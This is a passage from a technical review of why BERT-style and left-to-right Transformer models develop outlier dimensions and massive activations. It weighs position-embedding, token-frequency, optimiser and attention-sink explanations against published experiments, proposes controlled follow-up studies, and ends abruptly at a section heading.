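Pythia, a family of left-to-right models with many public checkpoints, offers a more detailed timeline. Macocco and colleagues counted the outlier dimensions in the last layer of Pythia-12B at 15 points in training and measured next-token accuracy with and without them. They count a dimension if its median size across 50,000 inputs is in the top 1% of all the layer's values. A selection of their results:

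| Step | Outlier dimensions | Of these, still outliers at the end | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 2,000 | 7 | 3 | 26.4% | 26.5% |
| 3,000 | 22 | 7 | 29.6% | 29.4% |
| 4,000 | 38 | 11 | 31.1% | 30.7% |
| 5,000 | 42 | 12 | 32.4% | 30.7% |
| 16,000 | 22 | 9 | 37.6% | 34.3% |
| 64,000 | 21 | 18 | 41.1% | 35.7% |
| 143,000 | 36 | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |

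Many outlier dimensions appeared around steps 3,000 to 4,000, when removing them lowered performance by less than half a point. As in the MultiBERTs, the damage from removal kept increasing for most of training, reaching 8.7 points. Unlike the MultiBERTs' two dimensions, the set of outliers changed a lot, and only 11 of the 38 outliers at step 4,000 were outliers in the finished model.

The first row is the most useful for the question about position. At step 500 the model had one outlier dimension, yet it already favoured common words such as *and*, *the* and *that*, and predicted only 667 different tokens. Macocco and colleagues infer that it learned to predict frequent words by other means and later began using the outlier dimensions to do so. Similarly, BERT could have used a position signal elsewhere before the outlier dimensions began to carry it.

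Massive activations, the extreme values that appear only at particular tokens, also grow during training. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, followed them in nine Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. For each layer they divided the largest hidden-state value by the median and fitted the ratio at training step t with a curve that has five parameters. With two symbols renamed to avoid a clash with LayerNorm's γ, the curve is

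r(t) = A·e^(−κx)·ln(x) + K, where x = τt + t₀

A sets the curve's height, κ sets how quickly growth gives way to decay, τ sets the speed, t₀ sets the starting point, and K is the level the curve eventually approaches. The logarithm makes the ratio rise quickly and then more slowly, and the exponential brings it back down. The ratio peaks where κ·x·ln(x) = 1. In many layers near the bottom and top of the models, it peaked within the first 60,000 steps and then declined. In middle layers, it was typically still rising when training ended at step 143,000.

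The fit is very close, with a mean R² of 0.984 over 188 layers, but a flexible curve with five free parameters should fit most smooth rises with at most one peak. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues offer no theoretical reason for this formula. They could predict the final level K fairly well from a model's architecture (R² of 0.85), but not τ, which has the most influence on when the peak comes (best R² of 0.06). They also caution that the formula may not carry over to encoders such as BERT.

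In a follow-up, *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, three of the same researchers (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) found a problem with the ratio. They trained a model with 51 million parameters and recorded the massive activation and the median separately. In one layer, the massive activation peaked near step 20,000 and then shrank, but the ratio kept rising to about 400 because the median was falling faster.

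The three-standard-deviation rule for BERT has the same weakness, because a LayerNorm parameter can end up more standard deviations from the mean when the other parameters draw closer together. The problem is worst at the start of training, when every γ is 1 and the standard deviation is 0, so a tiny change can look extreme. A study of BERT's checkpoints would also need to report the raw parameter values.

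McClendon and colleagues also tracked LayerNorm's scaling factor, γ, at the massive activation's dimension. This γ fell from about 1.0 to 0.69 as the activation grew, while the typical γ in that layer ended at about 1.25. The other large dimensions also had small scaling factors. Their model uses Pre-LN, so γ can't have made the dimension large. More likely, γ adjusted to a value that other weights had produced. A similar adjustment could explain the small outlying scaling factors in BERT, although BERT's γ acts directly on the hidden state.

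The largest dimensions emerged early in training. In Pythia-410M, the three dimensions that were largest at the end had been the top three since about step 4,000. In the 51-million-parameter model, the largest dimension changed among three before settling by about step 5,000. Warm-up in that model lasted only 300 steps, so the largest dimension had not yet settled when warm-up ended.

### Why step counts don't compare

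Outliers appear at step 50,000 in BERT-medium, 80,000 in the MultiBERTs and 3,000 in Pythia. These counts alone don't show that outliers appear much sooner in left-to-right models such as Pythia, because the amount of text processed in each step, or parameter update, differs widely between models. A MultiBERTs step processes 256 sequences of 512 tokens, about 131,000 tokens in all, while a Pythia step processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million.

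The training task matters as well. A left-to-right model learns from its prediction of nearly every token, while the MultiBERTs predicted at most 80 tokens per sequence. Converting the step counts gives very different pictures:

| Model and event | Steps | Tokens processed | Tokens predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs, seed 1: removing 218 first does clear harm | 80,000 | 10.5 billion | At most 1.6 billion |
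| Pythia-12B: 22 outlier dimensions in the last layer | 3,000 | 6.3 billion | 6.3 billion |
| Pythia-410M: top three dimensions settle | 4,000 | 8.4 billion | 8.4 billion |
| 51-million-parameter model: top dimension settles | 5,000 | 0.25 billion | 0.25 billion |

BERT's outliers take 27 times as many steps to appear as Pythia-12B's, but less than twice as many tokens processed and only about a quarter as many tokens predicted. Token counts aren't a consistent measure of timing across models either, since the last two rows describe similar events at similar step counts even though one model had seen 34 times as much text.

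McClendon and colleagues also used a peak learning rate six times that of the MultiBERTs, so Adam could move a parameter about six times as far per step. Even the MultiBERTs and the original BERT differed in how much text they processed per step. The original used shorter sequences for most of its training, and at that length it would have needed 320,000 steps to process the text that the MultiBERTs had seen by step 80,000.

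The rows of the table also describe different kinds of event. One is harm from removal, another is a count of large dimensions, and two are about which dimensions are largest. The order of events within one model is much better evidence than a comparison of dates across models.

### Whether the position signal comes first

No published study appears to have measured whether position information in BERT's outlier dimensions arises before, with or after the growth of their LayerNorm parameters. Nor does anyone appear to have tracked the outliers through the checkpoints of the other four MultiBERTs. Researchers have used those models to follow other quantities:

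- *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) compares the weights of all five. Their average rises first in some runs and falls first in others, although the pre-training loss falls at about the same rate in all of them. This is a good reason not to generalise from seed 1.
- *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) measures how the representations of all five reflect single tokens, pairs and triples. They align with single tokens within the first 100,000 steps, and most of the remaining training goes into representing tokens in context. Removing dimension 218 began to do harm at around the end of that first phase, which may be a coincidence.
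- *Subspace Chronicles* (2023) uses probes for a range of linguistic tasks. For many tasks, the checkpoint at step 20,000 already held nearly as much information as the final model. The researchers therefore retrained all five seeds and saved 29 additional checkpoints up to step 20,000, which lined up well with the official ones.

Those additional checkpoints cover the period in which BERT probably learns to use position, so they are well suited to the missing test. At every checkpoint, the test would record the raw γ and β and the position embeddings' values at the dimensions that later become outliers. It would also need a measure of position information that doesn't grow merely because the parameters do.

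Luo, Kulmizev and Mao's contribution score would not work, because a rising β can increase it without any change in position information. A better measure is the share of a dimension's variance that goes with the slot. One would run the same 1,000 texts of 512 tokens through each checkpoint, average the dimension's value at each slot, and calculate

share = variance of the slot averages / variance of all the values

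β cancels from both variances, and γ multiplies both by γ². If slots account for 2% of the variance before LayerNorm applies its parameters, they account for 2% afterwards, however extreme the parameters are. (Parameters in lower layers can still change the input.) Chance alone would give a share of about 0.1% with this much text. Slot 0 and the special tokens need a separate calculation, since a dimension that only marks [CLS] could otherwise appear to encode position in general.

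Each possible order would favour a different account:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The share rises while γ and β are still ordinary | The extreme parameters can't have started the position signal, which fits Luo, Kulmizev and Mao's account |
| The share and the parameters rise together | They may reinforce each other or have a common cause |
| The parameters become extreme while the share is still at chance | The dimension became large for some other reason and acquired position information later |
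| The share never exceeds chance | The dimension doesn't encode the slot on average |

The test should also establish when the model as a whole starts to use position. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) does this for a small language model by setting the position embeddings to zero at successive checkpoints. The model has begun to use them once zeroing them makes its predictions worse. The same procedure could be used on BERT to check whether it starts to use position when its loss suddenly falls.

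New training runs with the same seed but different warm-up lengths would be needed to separate these changes from the effect of warm-up. If the parameters always spread out as warm-up ends, but the model starts using position at some other time, the coincidence in Kovaleva's run was probably an effect of the learning rate. If the parameters instead spread out when the model starts using position, whatever the warm-up length, Luo, Xi and colleagues' explanation becomes much more likely.

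## Pre-training with position or token frequency changed

To find out whether position embeddings or token frequencies cause the outliers, one can change the suspected cause, train a new model and see whether outliers still appear. Luo and colleagues did this by removing the position embeddings, and Puccetti and colleagues did it by changing how often tokens occur. Each group got the result its own account predicts, but in both experiments the altered model was also worse at its task, which makes the results hard to interpret.

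### RoBERTa without position embeddings

Luo and colleagues trained two RoBERTa-base models from scratch on 158.4 million sentences from English Wikipedia, one with the usual learned position embeddings and one without position embeddings. Both ran for 200,000 steps with the same hyperparameters, and each run took about 35 hours on four A100 GPUs.

Dimension 81 had the largest of the 768 values in 82.56% of hidden states in the model with position embeddings. Luo and colleagues found no such dimension in the model without position embeddings, so they concluded that the outliers are "tied directly to positional information".

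However, the second model barely learned to predict words. Its validation perplexity was 354.0, against 4.3 for the first, which means that the typical probability it assigned to the correct word (the geometric mean) was 0.3% instead of 23%. More training wouldn't have helped much, because an order-blind model can't distinguish one [MASK] from another and so can do little better than predict words that are common in general or for the topic.

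The missing outlier could therefore mean that outliers come from position embeddings, or that they appear whenever a model learns to use context, which this model couldn't do. With one run per condition, it is also unknown how much the result varies between random seeds.

Skewed token frequencies are probably not enough to produce an outlier in a masked language model, at least in one that can't use context. Both models in this experiment were trained on the same text, with the same very common words. Guessing those words is most of what the order-blind model could do, yet it had no outlier.

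A follow-up that takes little compute could check early checkpoints of the normal model for outliers. In the DecBERT experiments, an ordinary BERT did no better than a position-free one until about step 8,000. If the normal RoBERTa already had an outlier at that point, a loss that high doesn't prevent outliers. Finding none would be weak evidence that it does, because the learning rate is so low during warm-up that Adam could have moved a parameter by only about 0.32.

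### BERT-medium with different token frequencies

Puccetti and colleagues trained three BERT-medium models on differently prepared text. All three started from the same initial weights and trained for 327,500 steps on inputs of up to 256 tokens:

- The *sentence* model had a [SEP] after every sentence.
- The *chunk* model had a single [SEP] at the end of each input, which made [SEP] roughly ten times rarer.
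- The *sentence-frequency* model had a [SEP] after every sentence, but with half of the occurrences of common tokens replaced by random rare ones. A token counted as common if it made up more than 0.001% of the corpus.

They then fine-tuned each model on MNLI, where guessing gives about 33%, and removed its outlier dimensions one at a time:

| Model | Intact | With one dimension removed |
|---|---|---|
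| Sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% without 378; 78.8% without 281 |
| Chunk | 79.2% | 47.4% without 378 |
| Sentence-frequency | 76.8% | 75.8% without 353; 74.4% without 362 |

Removing dimension 378 lowers the first two models' scores by 12.7 and 31.8 points, while no single removal lowers the third's by more than 2.4. Puccetti and colleagues conclude that the token frequencies in the training data contribute to the outliers, and that [SEP] is part of the effect.

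The evidence about [SEP] is weak. If its high frequency drove the outlier, making it ten times rarer should have reduced the damage from removing the outlier, but the damage more than doubled. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that a model with only one outlier relies on it more. That's plausible, since removing both of BERT-base's outliers did far more harm than the two single removals added together. A fair comparison would remove both 281 and 378 from the sentence model, but the paper doesn't report that. [SEP] was also still common in the chunk model's training text. It made up one token in 256, or 0.4%, which is about 400 times the threshold for a common token.

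The sentence-frequency result is more interesting, but it concerns how much the model depends on its outliers and isn't evidence that they disappeared. Puccetti and colleagues write that this model developed two outliers, but they don't give the sizes of its scaling factors and biases, which could be as extreme as those in the other two models.

They also point out that the altered model is worse overall, by 2.8 points on MNLI, which could explain part of the reduced effect.

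A bigger problem is that the replacement also damages word order. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 items, so tokens that each make up less than 0.001% of the text can account for at most about 30% of it. At least 70% of the tokens were therefore common, and between 35% and 50% of the text became random words. A pair of neighbouring words would survive only 25% to 42% of the time. Knowing which words are neighbours is much less useful in such a text, so the treatment changed the usefulness of position information as well as the token frequencies.

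The two experiments have similar weaknesses:

| | Position embeddings removed | Token frequencies changed |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Luo and colleagues | Puccetti and colleagues |
| Unintended change | The model can hardly use context | Many neighbouring words become random |
| Altered model's performance | Perplexity of 354.0, against 4.3 | 76.8% on MNLI, against 79.6% |
| Outcome measured | Extreme values in hidden states | Accuracy lost when a dimension is removed |
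| Result | No outlier found | Two outliers, with little harm from removing either |
| Runs per condition | 1 | 1 |

Both treatments make it harder for a model to learn from neighbouring words, which could explain both results. If outliers grow, or become important, as a model learns to use context, then both treatments should weaken them even if neither position embeddings nor token frequencies cause them directly. The loss is much worse in Luo's altered model, so this explanation casts more doubt on the position result than on the frequency result.

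### Models that receive position in other ways

Some published models already lack one of the suspected causes. XLNet, which handles position inside attention, is the clearest case among BERT's close relatives. Kovaleva and colleagues found that it still depends heavily on a few dimensions.

Left-to-right models add many more cases, because most recent ones use rotary position embeddings. These treat pairs of coordinates in each query and key as points in a plane and rotate them by an angle proportional to the token's position. If the angle per position is ω, a query at position p turns by pω and a key at position r by rω. Their dot product depends on the angle between them, so the positions affect the attention score only through (p − r)ω. *Beyond Sequence Order* (2026) notes that this puts no position term in the model's input. A related scheme, ALiBi, lowers the attention score in proportion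 to the distance between two tokens. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) lists LLaMA, GPT-J and PaLM as rotary models, and BLOOM and MPT as ALiBi models.

Of the eight models in which Macocco and colleagues found outlier dimensions in the last layer, seven use rotary embeddings. The exception is OPT-13B, which has learned position embeddings like BERT's. On the simplest version of the position account, OPT should have the most outlier dimensions, but it has the fewest, and removing them hardly affects its accuracy. (They are the most extreme, though, at 29 standard deviations above the mean on average, against 9 to 17 in the rotary models.)

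The size of the outliers varies greatly even among rotary models. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, measured values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Something other than the position scheme must cause this difference.

A position scheme can still affect where extreme values occur. *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (Jonasson, 2025) found outliers in the queries and keys of rotary models, mostly in coordinate pairs that rotate too slowly to make a full turn. But these differ from BERT's outliers, which are in the hidden states.

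### Position information without position embeddings

Outliers occur in rotary models, so they don't need position embeddings. They may still need position information, since the causal mask in a left-to-right model provides some even without those embeddings.

*Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a causal mask can reveal position. In a model with random initial weights, each token spreads its attention almost evenly over the tokens it can attend to. With a causal mask, the token at position m averages m roughly independent values, so the variance of the result is proportional to 1/m. At the 512th token it is 512 times smaller than at the first. In BERT, every token averages over the whole input, so the variance is the same at every position and can't be used to tell positions apart.

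Trained models also use this position information. Haviv and colleagues trained a probe to predict a token's position in a left-to-right model without position encodings. By the middle layers, the probe was about as accurate as one trained on a model with learned position embeddings. When they shuffled the words before a token, the model's loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11.

The left-to-right models show that a model can develop outliers without learned position vectors in its input. Outliers may still appear only in models that represent position in some form.

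An unusual input comes closer to testing the broader claim. Suppose that every token in a text is the same word. In a rotary model, attention then averages identical values. The weights add up to 1, so the average equals that value whatever the weights are, and every position gets the same hidden state. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, prove this for rotary, relative and ALiBi models and for models without position encodings. They also report that massive activations then appear at all positions. A trained rotary model can thus have extreme values at every token while its hidden states contain no information about position at all. (The model did learn from ordinary text, where position was available, so this separates what the values encode from how they arose only in the finished model.)

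Gu and colleagues used the same 0.3 threshold for attention sinks as Kiya and colleagues. When the input was a single token repeated, the share of heads with a sink at the first position fell from 92% to 0% in LLaMA2-7B, but only from 77% to 62% in GPT-2 XL, whose position embeddings distinguish the copies. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) describes the same contrast and reports that BLOOM, which uses ALiBi, also loses the sink.

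Gu and colleagues also ran the kind of controlled comparison that BERT lacks. They trained small left-to-right models, with about 60 million parameters besides the embeddings, on 5 billion tokens and changed only the position scheme:

| Position scheme | Validation loss | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.81 | 20.4% |
| Fixed sine and cosine vectors | 3.74 | 32.7% |
| Learned position embeddings | 3.79 | 33.1% |
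| Relative, as a term added to attention scores | 5.45 | 35.5% |
| ALiBi | 3.71 | 20.8% |
| Rotary | 3.73 | 18.2% |

Every model has sinks, including the one without position encodings. But models that use either of the two schemes that add position vectors to the input have noticeably more sinks than ALiBi or rotary models with a similar loss. If that difference holds across several seeds, position embeddings strengthen the effect but aren't necessary for it. However, attention sinks are not the same as LayerNorm outliers, and these models use Pre-LN. When Gu and colleagues switched to BERT's Post-LN arrangement, 13.5% of heads still had a sink, but the massive activations were in the vectors before LayerNorm, not in the hidden states after it.

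These runs also help answer the objection that Luo's model without position embeddings lacked the outlier because it failed to learn. The model with relative positions trained badly but had the most sinks. Another model, trained with very strong weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), had a similarly poor loss of 5.24 but sinks in only 0.01% of its heads. Poor learning can evidently occur with many sinks or almost none, so the perplexity of 354.0 in Luo's model doesn't by itself explain the missing outlier, though it remains a serious confound.

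### Images, proteins and sound

Puccetti and colleagues also looked for outliers in three models trained on data other than text. They found them in the Vision Transformer, but not in the protein model ESM or the audio model wav2vec 2.0. They attribute the absence to those two models' small vocabularies, which they put at 30 to 40 tokens, whereas language models have tens of thousands. Differences in how the models encode position complicate this comparison.

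The Vision Transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Like BERT, it has learned absolute position embeddings and a [CLS] token in position 0, but it has no vocabulary, because its patches are continuous arrays of pixel values. Removing both outlier dimensions harms it on the 100-class task, though it lowers the score by only 0.1 points on a 10-class task. Word frequencies therefore can't be necessary for outliers. The frequency account could be extended to common kinds of patch, such as blank sky, but nobody has measured whether the outlier dimensions respond to them. For now, this case fits the position account better than the frequency account.

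ESM has the opposite combination. It learns to predict masked amino acids, much as BERT predicts masked words, and the versions available at the time added absolute position embeddings to the input. These were fixed sine and cosine vectors in ESM-1 and learned vectors in ESM-1b. Puccetti and colleagues don't specify the version. But the most common amino acid is only about nine times as common as the rarest, whereas *the* is many thousands of times as common as a rare word. If ESM really has no outliers, then absolute position embeddings and masked prediction aren't enough to produce them. This is probably the best evidence from outside text for the frequency account, although proteins differ from sentences in many other ways.

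The audio model, wav2vec 2.0, can't help decide between the accounts because it lacks both suspected causes. It gets position from a convolution, which combines each stretch of sound with its neighbours, and its input is a continuous signal instead of words. The small vocabulary is also a doubtful explanation, because the set of about 30 characters belongs to versions fine-tuned to transcribe speech. In pre-training, the model builds its targets from two codebooks of 320 entries each.

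| Model | Absolute position embeddings | Very uneven token frequencies | Outlier dimensions | What the case counts against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | No | Yes | Yes | Position embeddings as a necessary cause |
| Rotary left-to-right models | No | Yes | Yes | Position embeddings as a necessary cause |
| Vision Transformer | Yes | No vocabulary | Yes | Word frequency as a necessary cause |
| ESM | Yes | No | None found | Position embeddings as a sufficient cause |
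| wav2vec 2.0 | No | No words | None found | Neither account |
| RoBERTa without position embeddings | No | Yes | None found | Word frequency as a sufficient cause |

The "none found" entries are weaker evidence than the others. Puccetti and colleagues give no measurements for ESM or wav2vec 2.0, and a search for dimensions that meet one criterion can miss those that meet another.

### Whether both causes contribute

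Puccetti and colleagues suggest that both position and frequency play a role, because the two outliers in each model cause damage in different layers. In BERT-base, dimension 381 does so in layers 4 to 6 and dimension 308 in layers 10 and 11. The researchers expect position embeddings to have more impact in the earlier layers.

This is a weak argument for the compromise, because these results don't match one dimension to position and the other to frequency. By their own reasoning, dimension 381 should be the positional outlier because it matters earlier, but its effect on performance also follows its correlation with token frequency. In RoBERTa, Luo and colleagues linked both outlier dimensions to position.

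Outliers occur in models without position embeddings and in models without a vocabulary, so neither is a necessary cause. But position and token frequency both seem to affect how strong the effect is. Gu's models had more attention sinks when the input included position vectors, and removing outliers did less harm in Puccetti's models when token frequencies were less uneven. One would expect this if training tends to produce outliers for some more general reason, and position and frequency influence how large or important they become.

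### A comparison at equal loss

Training several BERT-like encoders that differ only in how they receive position, then comparing them once they predict masked words equally well, would settle most of this. This is feasible, because Haviv and colleagues' masked language models reached almost the same perplexity with learned position embeddings (4.06), fixed sine and cosine vectors (4.07) and ALiBi (4.00). They didn't look for outliers, but comparing models with such similar scores would avoid the confound in Luo's experiment.

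When comparing the pre-trained models, matching their loss matters more than matching their number of training steps, because even left-to-right models, which can work without position encodings, learn more slowly without them. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) reports that a left-to-right model without position encodings had a worse loss than one with rotary encodings throughout training on 16 billion tokens.

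Five seeds per scheme would be reasonable. If all five models with learned embeddings had an outlier and none of the five rotary models did, chance alone would produce that split less than 1% of the time. Testing learned, sinusoidal, ALiBi and rotary positions would take 20 runs. If each used as much compute as one of Luo's runs, the total would be about 2,800 hours on one A100. The experiment would record each model's raw LayerNorm parameters, its hidden-state values and the harm from removing any outlier, because each earlier experiment measured only some of these.

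Token frequency also needs a cleaner test than replacing common words with random ones. One could give each common word 100 interchangeable copies in the vocabulary and pick a copy at random for each occurrence. A word that made up 5% of the text would become 100 tokens that each made up 0.05%, and every sentence would keep its order and meaning. To keep the loss comparable, one would add up the probabilities of a word's copies. The model might still learn to treat the copies as one word, in which case any outliers that survived could reflect word frequency rather than token frequency.

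ModernBERT, an encoder from 2024, uses rotary embeddings, but it also differs from BERT in many other ways. *BMFM-DNA* (2025), which applies the design to DNA, lists these changes. ModernBERT uses Pre-LN, has a different feed-forward network and limits attention in most layers to a small window. It also has no bias terms, so its LayerNorms have no β, and Kovaleva's rule, which requires both an extreme γ and an extreme β, can't apply. There seems to be no study of its outlier dimensions. If a study found no outliers, the rotary embeddings or any of the other changes could be the reason.

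DeBERTa, an encoder with relative positions inside attention, is closer to BERT in design. Li and Subramani found that the number of directions needed to describe its hidden states falls gradually from layer to layer. In Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia, that number collapses in the middle layers, where unusually large outliers also appear. But BERT has outliers and shows the same gradual fall as DeBERTa, so this pattern doesn't show that DeBERTa lacks them. Inspecting DeBERTa's LayerNorm parameters and hidden states directly would be a quick first step that requires no training.

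## Why training makes a few coordinates large

Neither position embeddings nor token frequencies explain why a strong signal would sit on one coordinate out of 768. This is odd because, as Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, each part of a Transformer reads the hidden state through one weight matrix and writes to it through another. One could therefore rotate all the hidden states, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same predictions from different coordinates. A signal of length 100 in an arbitrary direction would add only about 100/√768, or 3.6, to a typical coordinate, so no coordinate would stand out.

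This argument is weaker for BERT because LayerNorm gives each dimension its own γ and β. Researchers have also looked for causes in the optimiser, attention and normalisation itself, but none of these explanations starts from how BERT encodes position.

### The optimiser

Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, the optimiser used for BERT, keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. It then moves the weight by −η·m/√v (omitting a tiny constant in the denominator), where η is the learning rate.

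Suppose that two weights have had steady gradients of 0.8 and 0.02, and η is 0.01. The last two rows of the table describe the same weights in coordinates turned by 45°, take the step there and turn the result back:

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | −0.008 | −0.0002 |
| Adam | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| Gradient descent in turned coordinates | −0.008 | −0.0002 |
| Adam in turned coordinates | −0.014 | 0 |

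Gradient descent makes the same update whichever coordinates are used, but Adam's update depends on that choice. Adam moves the second weight 50 times as far as gradient descent does, so a small, consistent gradient on one coordinate can move it as fast as a large gradient would. This shows how Adam can break the symmetry between coordinates, but not why a few end up so large.

Elhage and colleagues came to suspect Adam by ruling out other causes in a language model with 200 million parameters. They first gave its normalisation a single scaling factor for all dimensions, but the outliers remained. Then they trained models with a fixed random rotation at every point where a layer reads or writes the hidden state. When all layers shared one rotation, the extreme values disappeared from the hidden states' coordinates but remained in the coordinates used inside the layers. When every read and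 write had its own rotation, only small outliers formed. All these models performed about as well as the original, so the concentration on single coordinates is a side effect that models don't need. Elhage and colleagues said they hadn't conclusively shown Adam to be the cause.

In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) compared Adam with gradient descent with momentum on a 12-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They measured excess kurtosis, which is near 0 for normally distributed values and large when a few values dominate. It rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. Both models reached the same loss, but gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports a similar difference in a simple image classifier, where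 both optimisers learned equally fast. Word frequencies and token positions can't explain the difference there, because an image classifier has neither.

Excess kurtosis measures only how unequal the coordinates are. A model trained with gradient descent could contain an equally strong signal spread over hundreds of coordinates and still have an excess kurtosis near 0. The comparison is therefore good evidence about where a strong signal ends up, but not about why the model has one.

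Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, tried to prevent outliers altogether in a left-to-right model with 1.4 billion parameters. They replaced Adam with Muon, which factors a gradient matrix as UΣVᵀ and updates the weights with UVᵀ, so every direction in the matrix gets equal weight whatever the coordinates. They also used one scaling factor per normalisation layer and added a learned matrix after the embeddings to spread out large values. These are the results after 100 billion tokens:

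| Training | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 | 11.4 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575 | 11.4 |
| Muon, including the embeddings | 361 | 11.7 |
| Muon with Adam for the embeddings, plus one of the other two changes | 67 or 703 | 11.2 or 12.3 |
| All three changes | 0.04 | 11.2 |

Replacing Adam alone did not remove the outliers. The full recipe did, without making the model worse, and none appeared when Park and colleagues used it to train on a trillion tokens. Learning to use context, one alternative explanation of Luo and colleagues' result without position embeddings, is therefore not enough to produce outliers.

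Changing the optimiser late seems to help much less. In *S2D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) used Muon to fine-tune a vision model already trained with Adam, and large outliers remained.

### Attention heads with nothing to add

An experiment on BERT itself supports the attention explanation. *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) starts from the fact that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head has to attend to something even when it has nothing useful to contribute for a token. In BERT, such heads put much of their attention on [SEP] and punctuation tokens, whose value vectors in those heads are small, so attending to them adds almost nothing to the hidden state.

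The head needs large differences between scores to put almost no attention on the other tokens. In a 128-token input, giving one token 99% of the attention requires a score about 9.4 higher than all the others, and 99.9% requires about 11.8. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so training can always reduce the unwanted attention a little by widening the gap.

LayerNorm shrinks the effect of increasing a value that is already large. If a token's other values have a typical size of 1, a raw value of 29 in one dimension becomes about 20 after normalisation, but getting to 27 takes a raw value of about 120. On this account, the feed-forward network has to produce ever larger numbers to give the next layer's attention a slightly stronger signal.

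Bondarenko and colleagues tested this by pre-training BERT-base with two alternative forms of attention:

- *Clipped softmax* stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts them off at zero. In the best version, a weight w becomes 1.025w − 0.025, or 0 if that is negative, so any weight below about 0.024 disappears.
- *Gated attention* multiplies each head's output for each token by a learned number between 0 and 1, so the head can switch itself off directly.

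They trained each version with two random seeds and measured the output of the attention layers:

| Attention | Perplexity | Largest value | Kurtosis | Perplexity after rounding to 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.49 | 735 | 3,076 | 1,294 |
| Clipped softmax | 4.39 | 21.5 | 80 | 4.52 |
| Gated | 4.45 | 39.2 | 201 | 4.65 |

Clipped softmax with a constant of 0.025 made the largest value 34 times smaller, and the model predicted masked words slightly better. Smaller constants clip less and left larger values, 407 at 0.005, 198 at 0.01 and 39 at 0.015. Clipping only at the top, which allows attention weights of exactly 1 but not 0, left the largest value at 741. This is what one would expect if the model needed the large values to bring attention weights close to zero.

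For BERT, this is a better-controlled experiment than removing the position embeddings. The altered models still had position embeddings, ordinary text and ordinary LayerNorm, and they learned their task, so these conditions are not enough to produce outliers of the usual size. The gated result is less certain, because the largest values were still between 58 and 177 with other gate designs. The experiment's results also don't include LayerNorm's γ and β, so it is unknown whether any dimension would still meet Kovaleva's rule.

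Clipped softmax worked less well in OPT-125m, a left-to-right model, where it reduced the largest value but raised the kurtosis from 1,778 to 19,728. Liao and Monz (2024), in *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?*, later proposed a version of clipped softmax that also works for left-to-right models.

Park's model also complicates the attention account, because its heads still gave the first token a very large share of the attention although no outliers remained. In the model trained with Adam, the queries and keys of such heads had a few very large coordinates, while in Park's model the magnitude was spread over many coordinates. Heads can evidently ignore tokens even when the model has no outliers. So attention may require large score differences, while the optimiser and the architecture determine whether a few coordinates produce them.

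### Normalisation as a volume control

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue that models use the shrinking effect of a large coordinate to control the strength of the remaining values. They studied models with RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the values without first subtracting the mean.

Take the vector (a, 1, 2, −2), with scaling factors of 0.05 for the first coordinate and 1 for the rest:

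| a | After dividing by the root mean square | After applying the scaling factors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63, 0.63, 1.26, −1.26 | 0.03, 0.63, 1.26, −1.26 |
| 4 | 1.60, 0.40, 0.80, −0.80 | 0.08, 0.40, 0.80, −0.80 |
| 12 | 1.94, 0.16, 0.32, −0.32 | 0.10, 0.16, 0.32, −0.32 |

Raising a from 1 to 12 makes the other three values about four times smaller without changing their proportions. The small scaling factor then almost removes a itself from the output. Qiu and colleagues prove a general limit. If g is the largest scaling factor, ε is the outlier's scaling factor as a fraction of g, and s is the outlier's share of the vector's squared length, the root mean square of the output can't exceed

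g·√(1 − s + ε²s)

When ε is small, this limit falls towards zero as s approaches 1.

Even a constant outlier, which carries no information about the token itself, can preserve information about the size of the token's other values. If a is 0, doubling the other three values doesn't change the output, because normalisation removes the change in size. If a is always 12, doubling them raises the second output value from 0.16 to 0.30.

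The experiments used a 2-billion-parameter model whose largest activation was about 6,000. Capping activations at 100 made training fail, and capping them at 1,000 raised the final loss from 1.964 to 1.970. Much of this damage came from attention. With gated attention, even a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003, a difference that might be due to the random seed. Better evidence for the rescaling account is that adding an explicit gate after each normalisation reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and lowered the loss from 1.957 to 1.951.

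In one of the larger models Qiu and colleagues studied, the scaling factor γ at the outlier dimension fell as low as 0.004, while most other scaling factors stayed near 1. BERT-base has a similarly small γ at dimension 381 in every output LayerNorm, and at 308 in most of them. But Qiu and colleagues studied Pre-LN models, whereas in BERT a small γ also shrinks the outlier in the hidden state, so something has to make it large again. Nobody appears to have tested whether BERT uses its outliers for rescaling.

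### Chance and weight decay

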